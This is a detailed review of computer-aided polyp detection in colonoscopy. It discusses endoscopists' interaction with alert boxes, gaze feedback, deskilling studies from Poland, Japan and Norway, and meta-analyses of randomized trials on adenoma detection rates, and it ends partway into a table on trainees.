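CADe helps find an additional adenoma only if the adenoma is in view, the detector marks it, the endoscopist hasn't already noticed it, and the endoscopist acts on the alert. In a hypothetical example with 100 adenomas, the endoscopist finds 75 unaided, 10 never come into view, and 15 are visible but overlooked. The detector marks 90% of those 15, and the endoscopist acts on 70% of those alerts. The gain is 15 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 9.5 adenomas, which raises the total from 75 to about 84.

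The table shows how the gain changes when one of these numbers changes.

| Change to the example | Extra adenomas found, compared with 75 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| The detector marks all 15 overlooked adenomas | 10.5 |
| The endoscopist accepts every correct alert | 13.5 |
| The detector marks only 60% of the overlooked adenomas | 6.3 |
| The endoscopist relies on the boxes and notices only 65 unaided | 5.8 |
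| The endoscopist exposes less of the bowel, so 20 never come into view | 0.1 |

Making the detector perfect would add only one adenoma, while having the endoscopist believe every correct alert would add four. The last two rows differ so much because alert boxes can make up for an endoscopist who notices less, but not for one who exposes less of the lining.

The 90% is probably an overestimate, because the polyps that people overlook tend to be hard for detectors too. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), four of the five polyps that GI Genius took longest to mark were also among the five that people took longest to spot.

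After looking at the box drawn by an alert, the endoscopist still has to judge what the lesion is, decide whether to remove it, and remove it, as Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*. If the endoscopist mistakes a marked adenoma for a harmless polyp and leaves it in place, it does not count toward the ADR.

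### What the Stanford endoscopists thought

Watkins and colleagues questioned the endoscopists from a Stanford trial in which GI Genius did not improve detection. Of the 24 who had taken part, 22 answered a survey before they learned the result and 21 answered another afterward. The researchers then interviewed 11 of them.

Lack of enthusiasm doesn't explain the result. The endoscopists used the device in 97% of examinations. In the first survey, 17 of 21 trusted it to detect polyps on the screen, and 15 of 21 wanted it for all their colonoscopies. In the interviews, they described it as a comforting second set of eyes, and some enjoyed trying to spot polyps before it did.

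The alerts annoyed many of the endoscopists. Nine of 21 found the false boxes bothersome, eight of 20 disliked the sound, and 12 turned it off. The most common written complaint was false alerts, for example from bubbles or the Endocuff, a device that fits on the tip of the colonoscope. Watkins and colleagues doubt that muting the sound mattered much, because the box was still easy to see.

Nine of 21 endoscopists believed the device had improved their performance, but only two thought it had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps that they had missed. Thirteen of the 21 said the trial's result surprised them, and they disagreed about its cause.

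| Possible explanation | Agreed (of 21) | Disagreed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CADe didn't find many polyps that endoscopists would have missed | 13 | 6 |
| The box appeared so often that endoscopists may have ignored it | 7 | 11 |
| Endoscopists relaxed their effort to expose the lining | 6 | 12 |
| The result was a chance outlier | 5 | 11 |
| Endoscopists almost always decided that the marked bumps weren't polyps | 4 | 11 |

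These answers can't show how often endoscopists dismissed correct alerts. An endoscopist who wrongly dismisses an alert remembers it as false, and would also conclude that the device had found few extra polyps. Some interviewees suggested that their colleagues had dismissed real polyps this way. Watkins et al. consider this possible but didn't measure it. Researchers could measure it in a tandem trial by checking whether lesions found at the second examination had already been boxed during the first. Without such a count, the 70% in the example above is a guess.

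Endoscopists in the top third for ADR were more likely than the others to think that CADe had led people to put less effort into exposing the lining (P = 0.023). However, the researchers compared the three groups on more than 30 questions, so one or two differences this large would be likely by chance. And 10 of 21 respondents thought the device had made them concentrate *more* on exposing the lining.

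Watkins and colleagues suspect that failing to expose a polyp is a bigger problem than overlooking one on the screen. They suggest that endoscopists in the successful randomized trials may also have exposed more of the lining when they used CADe, so the boxes may have produced only part of the gain. This would help explain why the same product did well in those trials and not at Stanford, but the surveys offer no direct evidence for it.

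Some respondents argued that Stanford's detection rates were already too high to improve. Watkins and colleagues reject this, because the endoscopists with the lowest rates still had room to improve and might have been expected to do so. One interviewee guessed that doctors at an academic center, who do fewer colonoscopies, suffer less from mental fatigue than those in busy community clinics and so have less need of help. The study didn't test this. Its picture of attitudes before the trial is also uncertain, because the endoscopists described them from memory. (Ladabaum, who also led the trial, has been a consultant for Medtronic, GI Genius's distributor.)

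### Boxes, sounds and other kinds of alert

Products raise alerts in different ways. *Toward a Human-Centered AI-assisted Colonoscopy System in Australia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives to GI Genius's box. EndoBRAIN, a Japanese product, plays a sound and lights up the corners in yellow, leaving the picture clear. CAD EYE offers boxes, a circle around the picture, and a separate map showing the polyp's position.

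A box shows exactly where to look but covers part of the picture, while a lit corner covers nothing but leaves the endoscopist to find the polyp. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, clinicians compared seven markers and preferred wide blue circles, though the marker they preferred may not be the one that helps them find the most polyps.

Chen and colleagues also did a small field study at a hospital in South Australia. They watched one colonoscopy, done without AI, and interviewed three gastroenterologists, one of whom had used CAD EYE. The gastroenterologists talked mostly about how well the detector performs and gave little thought to how it presents results. The companies the researchers met had similar priorities. Large companies wanted data and annotations, and start-ups planned to deal with user experience later, on their own.

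The interviewees also wanted software to check withdrawal time, photograph polyps, estimate their size and write the report. Timing the withdrawal could address a cause of missed polyps that detection boxes can't fix. With only three interviewees, though, the study is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what endoscopists in general want.

Chen and colleagues mention early users who complained of "AI fatigue" from too much information on the screen. This differs from the tiredness of a long working day, and neither the Australian study nor the Stanford study measured how either affects detection.

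### Reaction time and gaze

GI Genius often marks a polyp before an endoscopist would notice it, but this may not help the endoscopist spot it any faster. Troya and colleagues showed 29 short video clips to 21 people, about half of them experienced in colonoscopy. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each, and the others contained only false alerts. Everyone watched all the clips twice, three weeks apart, once with GI Genius's boxes and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

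The software marked the polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds. The participants took 2.97 seconds without the boxes and 2.90 seconds with them, so the boxes made them only 0.07 seconds faster, although the software was 1.8 seconds faster than they were unaided. Troya and colleagues suggest that the participants needed the extra time to check whether each box was right.

The boxes didn't help participants find more polyps either. The median participant found 16 of the 17 both with and without the software, which left hardly any room for improvement. The experiment is therefore a better test of speed than of whether boxes reveal polyps people would otherwise miss.

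When the boxes were on, participants mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six cases rather than four. So people sometimes believe alerts they should dismiss. A closer look during a real examination should prevent some of these mistakes.

Participants wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at false boxes for less than half the time the boxes were on the screen, and for only about 25% of the time when the boxes lasted less than a second. This is partly because moving the eyes takes time. But endoscopists may give brief correct alerts just as little attention, and many of GI Genius's correct alerts were brief in the FDA's 2021 data.

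The participants' eyes also traveled less with the software on. The median distance fell by about 6% across all clips (from 249 to 233 cm) and by about 11% in clips without a polyp (from 369 to 330 cm). Troya and colleagues interpret this as people waiting for a box to appear instead of searching. The boxes may instead have made the search more efficient, but that is less plausible for the clips in which every box was false. The experiment can't show whether the change would cause anyone to miss a polyp.

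### Prompting endoscopists to look at the edge of the screen

Where endoscopists look seems to matter, as well as how much their eyes move. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, note that endoscopists who look longer at the edges of the screen have higher adenoma detection rates. The EYE-SIGHT trial tested whether prompting endoscopists to do this would help them find more adenomas. It ran at four Japanese hospitals from September 2024 to July 2025, according to GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* (2026).

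An eye tracker on the monitor followed the endoscopist's gaze during withdrawal. The system divided the screen into a five-by-five grid and treated the outer 16 segments as the edge. It played a high tone when the endoscopist was looking at the edge and a low warning tone when they weren't. In the control group, the tone never changed. The system didn't analyze the picture for polyps, so this was not a trial of CADe.

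The trial randomized 400 patients, and 18 endoscopists did the examinations. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | With gaze feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the edge | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| ADR | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Observation time | 8.4 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

The outer segments make up 64% of the grid (16/25), but even with feedback the endoscopists spent much less than 64% of their time looking at them. Only endoscopists who had started with less than 26% of their gaze on the edge improved.

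A 14-point gain in ADR is surprisingly large for an eight-point shift in gaze. The endoscopists knew which patients were in the feedback group, and a warning tone may have made them more attentive in general. The difference in adenomas per colonoscopy, the trial's main measure, was barely statistically significant (P = 0.046). Like many CADe trials, EYE-SIGHT found no increase in advanced adenomas or SSLs.

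Still, the result suggests that endoscopists can overlook fewer visible adenomas even without software that recognizes polyps. Gaze feedback might also work well with CADe, which can draw attention only to polyps it has recognized. EYE-SIGHT didn't test the combination.

### A Polish study of detection without the software

If endoscopists get used to waiting for alert boxes, they might find fewer polyps when the software is off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centers that had introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID in late 2021 for a randomized screening trial. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so colonoscopies done for other reasons also used AI on some days and not on others.

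The researchers compared these patients' colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

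| | Before AI arrived | Afterward, AI off | Afterward, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

ADR without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if the endoscopists missed more adenomas, these seem to have been mainly smaller or lower-risk ones.

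Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They add that if endoscopists in a randomized trial alternate between working with and without AI, and do worse than usual on days without it, the control group will have an unusually low ADR and CADe will appear to help more than it does.

### Could something else explain the fall?

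The study wasn't randomized, so the patients may have had fewer adenomas in the later period. That could explain why ADR was lower than before even with AI on. Another possible explanation is that the endoscopists had become less attentive and the software made up for only part of the loss. In the later period, ADR differed by about 3 points between days with and without AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

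The share of men among the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised ADR, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. An unmeasured difference could therefore remain.

A likely source of such a difference is the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centers used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work may have tired or hurried the endoscopists.

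This objection is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The study didn't count screening examinations, so at least part of the increase replaced other work. The patients from the waiting lists may matter more, because they could have had a lower risk of adenomas than the centers' earlier patients. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which would have helped show whether the endoscopists were rushing.

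Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The center with the highest initial ADR, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. The five female endoscopists' combined ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the centers that started high.

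Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. A changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either would have the same effect on a patient examined without AI.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that a shift of attention isn't always harmful. An endoscopist who leaves some of the watching to the software might put more effort into exposing the lining. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice sessions with AI switched off. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees.

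In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and agree that only well-designed trials can show whether the effect is real. The original paper proposes randomized crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work under both conditions in random order.

### Later studies from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in ADR at one Japanese center from 2021 to 2023, when half of the center's examination rooms had CADe. The study followed 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe to 2,356 similar ones without it. They tracked ADR with a running total that rises when results are above a reference level and falls when they are below it.

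In examinations without CADe, endoscopists who started with an ADR of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. But endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a harmful effect of the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of CADe systems.

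Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favorably. They point out that endoscopists found more large adenomas and more cancers without CADe, and suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial lesions. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group confirms that cancers made up 1.8% of findings without CADe and 0.7% with it, but attributes the difference to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients.

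The percentages exaggerate the difference. The reply reports 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, which is 1.3% and 0.7% of the 2,356 colonoscopies in each group. For adenomas with severely abnormal cells, the reply gives 4.6% and 3.0%, but the counts, 79 and 72, are 3.4% and 3.1% of colonoscopies. The published percentages are apparently shares of all the lesions found, which fall automatically when CADe reveals more small polyps. The difference in cancers is still hard to attribute to chance alone (P ≈ 0.03). But the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and boxes on tiny polyps seem unlikely to have made endoscopists overlook so many lesions that large. Differences between the patients are a more plausible explanation.

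*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, comes closest to directly testing what happens when endoscopists stop using CADe. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without CADe, then with GI Genius, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which Norway's quality registry uses as a substitute for ADR.

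| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found significantly more polyps with CADe. After CADe was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so a modest loss of skill is still possible, although a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely on this measure.

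The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists no longer have the software. (Mori co-wrote both studies.) The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it might not show a decline limited to the smallest adenomas.

There is less evidence on people who learn colonoscopy with CADe from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with it later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, but their retrospective study included only six endoscopists. In the Norwegian study, some of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the software was removed, too few to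 show whether any one of them had lost or gained skill.

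## What have randomized trials found?

On average, endoscopists in randomized trials found adenomas in more patients when they used CADe. In a 2024 analysis of 44 trials, ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. The gain has been smaller in recent trials and in trials run at several hospitals, and most of the extra adenomas are tiny. Several trials found no significant gain. Most of those were too small to rule out a rise of 5 percentage points, but nearly all ruled out one as large as the 8-point average.

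### The first trials

The first large trial came from China in 2019. Wang and colleagues randomized 1,058 patients at one hospital, and ADR was 29.1% with CADe and 20.3% without it. The Italian trial of GI Genius mentioned earlier, by Repici and colleagues, followed in 2020 with expert endoscopists at three centers. The gain in ADR was larger, at 14.4 percentage points.

Small adenomas accounted for most of the increase in detection in the Italian trial. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Neither trial measured later cancers.

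Several teams planning later trials chose how many patients to enroll by assuming a rise of about 9 points, as in the Chinese trial. Their trials were therefore too small to detect a much smaller rise.

### Averages over dozens of trials

A 2023 pooled analysis of 21 trials with 18,232 patients found an ADR of 44.0% with CADe and 35.9% without it, according to the American College of Physicians' *Studies show mixed results for artificial intelligence during colonoscopies* (2023). Endoscopists using CADe also removed more polyps that had no potential to become cancer, 0.52 per colonoscopy compared with 0.34, or about one extra for every five or six patients.

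The larger analysis followed in 2024, when Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that ADR rose and that adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) increased from 0.78 to 0.98. CADe did better in 40 of the 44 trials, but the size of the gain varied a lot.

Shinozaki and colleagues analyzed results by product across 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Ten of the 16 products raised ADR significantly. The table shows the four products with the most trials. The last column is calculated assuming that, without CADe, endoscopists would find adenomas in 250 of 1,000 patients.

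| Product | Trials | Risk ratio for ADR (95% credible interval) | Extra patients with an adenoma found, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENDO-AID | 5 | 1.26 (1.14–1.40) | 65 |
| EndoScreener | 5 | 1.21 (1.07–1.37) | 52 |
| CAD EYE | 12 | 1.18 (1.10–1.26) | 45 |
| GI Genius | 11 | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) | 37 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, and no trial in the analysis compared two products directly. Results also varied widely within a single product. The difference in ADR across the 11 trials of GI Genius ranged from a loss of 4 points in people with Lynch syndrome to a gain of 15 points in a small German trial.

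Shinozaki and colleagues also converted their risk ratios into extra detections for patients with a higher starting ADR, assuming the ratio stays the same. But the ratio has to shrink at some point when endoscopists already find adenomas in half of their patients or more. For one Chinese product and a starting ADR of 50%, the upper end of their range is 1,240 patients with an adenoma per 1,000 examined, which is impossible.

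### Where the gain is larger and smaller

Shinozaki and colleagues list the number of patients in each trial and the number with an adenoma. The totals below add up these counts as if each group of trials were one large trial, which is cruder than a proper meta-analysis but shows roughly where the gain comes from.

| Trials included | Number of trials | ADR with CADe | ADR without | Gain (points) |
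|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 6.7 |
| Published 2019–2022 | 15 | 39.5% | 30.6% | 8.8 |
| Published 2023–2025 | 33 | 47.4% | 41.5% | 5.9 |
| One center | 26 | 41.8% | 33.6% | 8.2 |
| Several centers | 22 | 47.9% | 42.3% | 5.6 |
| Up to 1,000 patients | 36 | 45.2% | 37.6% | 7.6 |
| More than 1,000 patients | 12 | 45.4% | 39.6% | 5.8 |
| Researchers linked to a CADe maker | 29 | 46.1% | 39.9% | 6.2 |
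| No such link | 19 | 43.8% | 36.2% | 7.6 |

The gain in ADR is about 3 points smaller in the later trials and in those with several centers. These groups overlap, and both had higher ADRs without CADe, so we can't tell from the table which factor explains the smaller gain. A hospital running a trial today could probably expect a gain of about 6 points, rather than the 8 points in the published averages.

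Publication bias would inflate the averages if researchers or journals were less likely to publish small trials with disappointing results. Downes and colleagues consider this a possible problem, but Shinozaki and colleagues found no clear sign of it in their statistical tests. The smaller trials in the table show a larger gain than the bigger ones, but the difference is less than 2 points and could be due to chance. Large trials usually get published whatever they find, and their gain is still 5.8 points, so publication bias is unlikely to account for most of the effect.

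Links to manufacturers don't explain it either. The gain was slightly larger in the trials without them.

### Why a halved miss rate adds only a few points to ADR

Some of the 44 trials were tandem trials, in which each patient had two examinations. In these, the adenoma miss rate was 35.3% without CADe and 16.1% with it. This difference is roughly consistent with the rise in ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%, although it looks much larger.

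A first examination that misses 35.3% of the adenomas finds 64.7%, and one that misses 16.1% finds 83.9%. So cutting the miss rate by more than half means finding about 30% more adenomas (83.9/64.7 ≈ 1.30), which is close to the 26% rise in APC across all the trials.

ADR rises less because it counts patients, and some of the extra adenomas are in patients who already had one detected. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have adenomas (20 have one, 10 have two and 10 have three, for a total of 70) and that the endoscopist is equally likely to find each adenoma.

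| | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding each adenoma | 64.7% | 83.9% |
| Adenomas found (of 70) | 45.3 | 58.7 |
| Patients with one adenoma who have it found (of 20) | 12.9 | 16.8 |
| Patients with two who have at least one found (of 10) | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Patients with three who have at least one found (of 10) | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| ADR | 31.3% | 36.5% |

Colonoscopy almost always finds at least one adenoma in a patient who has three, so CADe can barely raise the ADR in that group. Overall, ADR rises by only 5 points. Real trials found a similar increase. In the seven that Shinozaki and colleagues class as tandem trials, ADR at the first examination was 42.3% with CADe (554 of 1,309 patients) and 36.2% without it (479 of 1,325).

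In a trial of 231 patients, Japanese trainees had a lower miss rate with CAD EYE than without it (25.6% against 38.6%), but their ADR was also slightly lower (58.4% against 61.0%). In a trial this small, a few more patients with adenomas in the group examined without CAD EYE could hide a gain in ADR. The miss rate depends less on such differences because it compares each patient's first examination with the same patient's second.

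In the usual tandem trial, one group has CADe first and a standard examination second, and the other group has them in the reverse order. This design widens the measured difference in miss rates because the second examination is better at revealing misses in the group that started without CADe. If an endoscopist found 75% of the remaining adenomas in any examination with CADe and 65% in any without it, the measured miss rates would be 17.8% for the group that had CADe first and 28.8% for the other group, a gap of 11 points. The gap would be 8 points if both groups had a standard second examination.

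### Trials that found no gain

The table shows seven trials in which ADR was about the same with and without CADe. In the last three, the researchers had planned for a much larger effect or a much lower starting ADR, or had enrolled few patients.

| Trial | Patients analyzed | ADR with CADe | ADR without | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, GI Genius (2023) | 3,213 | 64.2% | 62.0% | 2.2 (−1.1 to 5.5) |
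| Germany, CAD EYE (2025) | 1,627 | 40.6% | 38.3% | 2.4 (−2.4 to 7.1) |
| Congress abstract (2025) | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 0.8 (−4.5 to 6.1) |
| Japan, EndoBRAIN-EYE (2025) | 998 | 50.7% | 54.5% | −3.8 (−10.0 to 2.4) |
| Germany, EndoMind (2026) | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| US, EndoVigilant (2023) | 769 | 35.9% | 37.2% | −1.3 (−8.1 to 5.6) |
| Europe and Canada, Discovery (2024) | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.3) |

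The Spanish trial is the largest. Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, randomized people with a positive fecal immunochemical test (FIT). Their main measure was advanced neoplasia, meaning advanced adenomas and advanced serrated polyps. Endoscopists found it in 34.8% of patients with GI Genius and 34.6% without it. The risk ratio was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.10, so the true effect probably lies between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 3.5. Endoscopists did find more flat lesions, more adenomas in the upper part of the colon and more lesions of 5 mm or less. (Medtronic, which distributes GI Genius, was the main funder.)

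In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) tested EndoMind at five German private practices, whereas most trials take place in academic hospitals. The ten endoscopists had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, and most of the patients had come for screening or surveillance. The researchers excluded a sixth practice, with 200 patients, because they couldn't match its videos to its reports.

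In the US trial of EndoVigilant at four community hospitals, APC was 0.73 with CADe and 0.67 without it, which was also not a significant difference. A second, smaller US trial of the same product found an ADR of 68.5% with CADe and 80.0% without it. That trial had 244 patients at one center, and one or two such results are likely by chance among 48 trials, so the result is less alarming than it would be on its own.

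In the European–Canadian trial, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, about 40% of patients had a colonoscopy because of symptoms or other complaints, 41% for surveillance and the rest for screening. The mean number of adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.66 in both trial arms. The researchers excluded 84 of the 581 people enrolled, many more than planned.

The other 2025 result comes from a congress abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*. A quarter of the trial's patients had a positive FIT, and the rest had come for primary screening. Advanced adenomas were found slightly less often with CADe (5.5% against 7.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. Sessile serrated lesions were found more often with CADe (9.0% against 6.0%).

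### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each group depends on the two detection rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

For a rise in ADR from 35% to 40%, this gives 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 patients per group. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large.

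| Rise in ADR | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 35% to 45% | about 370 |
| 35% to 40% | about 1,470 |
| 35% to 37% | about 9,000 |

Lux and colleagues had planned for a rise in ADR from 25% to 34%, and the European–Canadian team from 18% to 27%. In both trials, ADR without CADe was much higher than expected. If CADe raised ADR from 35% to 40%, the EndoMind trial would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the increase, the EndoVigilant trial about 30%, and the European–Canadian trial about 20%. Lux and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients per group; the formula above gives about 13,500.

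A null result in one of these trials isn't evidence that CADe does nothing. EndoMind's interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7, so it includes a gain of 5 points, which would be useful. Among the null trials in the table, only the Japanese trial's interval excludes a gain that large.

Still, bad luck and small samples can't explain all seven results. The 8-point average gain lies outside every interval except the European–Canadian one. If CADe raised ADR by even 6.7 points everywhere, the Spanish trial would have had about a 98% chance of a significant result. Across all seven trials combined, ADR was 50.7% with CADe and 49.6% without it. This difference understates CADe's average gain because the trials were picked for their null results, but it suggests that the gain really is smaller in some settings.

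It is harder to tell which settings those are. Realistic conditions alone don't seem to be the reason, because the British COLO-DETECT trial also tested GI Genius in routine practice, at 12 centers, and found an ADR of 56.6% with it and 48.4% without. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes an analysis of 23 trials that traced much of the variation to differences in withdrawal time and in the ADR without CADe.

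### Two trials from 2026 with mixed results

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of aetherAI Endo, a Taiwanese product, at four hospitals with high ADRs. Among 1,356 patients, ADR was 58.5% with CADe and 53.3% without it. The difference of 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.5) just missed statistical significance.

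Hsu and colleagues report that CADe was noninferior, but their margin of 10 percentage points was wide enough that a product that probably lowered ADR by a few points could also have passed. The increase in APC, from 1.20 to 1.41 (P = 0.01), is better evidence of a benefit. More patients in the CADe group were also due for another colonoscopy in three to five years (10.4% against 7.2%).

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions* (Spada, Cesaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an Italian trial of GI Genius in 1,009 people with a positive fecal immunochemical test (FIT). As in Spain, there was no significant difference in the main outcome. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 21.3% of patients with CADe and 20.5% without it. But the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was higher with CADe, at 67.6% compared with 59.8%, as was the mean number of adenomas per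 colonoscopy (APC), at 1.82 compared with 1.34.

In the editorial *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), Puig and Pellisé suggest a "ceiling effect", in which CADe can't add much that matters where endoscopists already do well. (Pellisé was also one of the Spanish researchers.) This is plausible for advanced adenomas but less so for adenomas in general, because the Italian endoscopists started at nearly the same ADR as the Spanish ones and still gained 8 points with the same product. ADR also rose among the Taiwanese patients with a positive FIT, from 57.4% to 65.3%. However, the Spanish and Italian gains may not really differ, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed 5.6 points about one time in ten.

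### Mostly small adenomas

The Italian trial shows most clearly what the extra adenomas are. Its two groups were almost equal in size, so their counts can be compared directly.

| Size of adenoma | Found with CADe (506 patients) | Found without (503 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 675 | 437 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 140 | 132 |
| 10 mm or more | 104 | 106 |

Of the 247 extra adenomas, 238 were 5 mm or less. In Taiwan, such adenomas made up about three quarters of the gain in APC. In the EndoMind trial, the total hardly changed (261 adenomas with CADe and 264 without), but with CADe more were under 6 mm (193 against 162) and fewer were larger. CADe's boxes around tiny polyps could conceivably have distracted endoscopists from larger ones. But there were few larger adenomas, and the Italian results show no such loss.

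The pooled trials do not rule out a small gain in detection of advanced adenomas. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) stresses that the number detected per colonoscopy did not differ significantly in the 44-trial analysis (0.16 with CADe and 0.15 without it, with a confidence interval for the difference of −0.01 to 0.02). But in the same analysis, the share of patients with an advanced lesion was 16% higher with CADe, with an interval of 2% to 32%. Downes and colleagues analyzed each product separately and found no significant increase in that share for any of them.

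A large gain was unlikely because endoscopists rarely miss advanced adenomas. Spada and colleagues cite a miss rate of 9%. Even finding every missed advanced adenoma would have raised the Italian detection rate only from 20.5% to about 22.5% (20.5/0.91). A trial would need about 6,600 patients per group to detect that difference, and theirs had about 500.

Exposing more of the colon's lining may help more with advanced adenomas. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy* pools trials in which endoscopists combined CADe with Endocuff, a cuff that flattens the folds. The combination raised ADR by a relative 13% compared with CADe alone, and raised the detection rate for advanced adenomas by 62% compared with standard colonoscopy. The researchers couldn't show that adding the cuff to CADe increased detection of advanced adenomas (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval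 0.93 to 1.57).

CADe can also lead endoscopists to remove more harmless polyps. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, the number of harmless polyps rose from 203 without CADe to 263 with it. They report no significant increase because harmless polyps made up 19.8% of all polyps in both groups, but the total number of polyps was higher with CADe. The number matters more than the share to patients and to the pathologists who examine the tissue. In Taiwan, the share of patients who had a harmless polyp removed was similar in both groups (4.6% with CADe and 4.1% without it).

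### Trainees and less-experienced endoscopists

CADe seems to improve adenoma detection about as much for trainees as for other endoscopists. The October 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found a risk ratio for ADR of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.29).

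| Trial | Endoscopists | ADR with CADe | ADR without |
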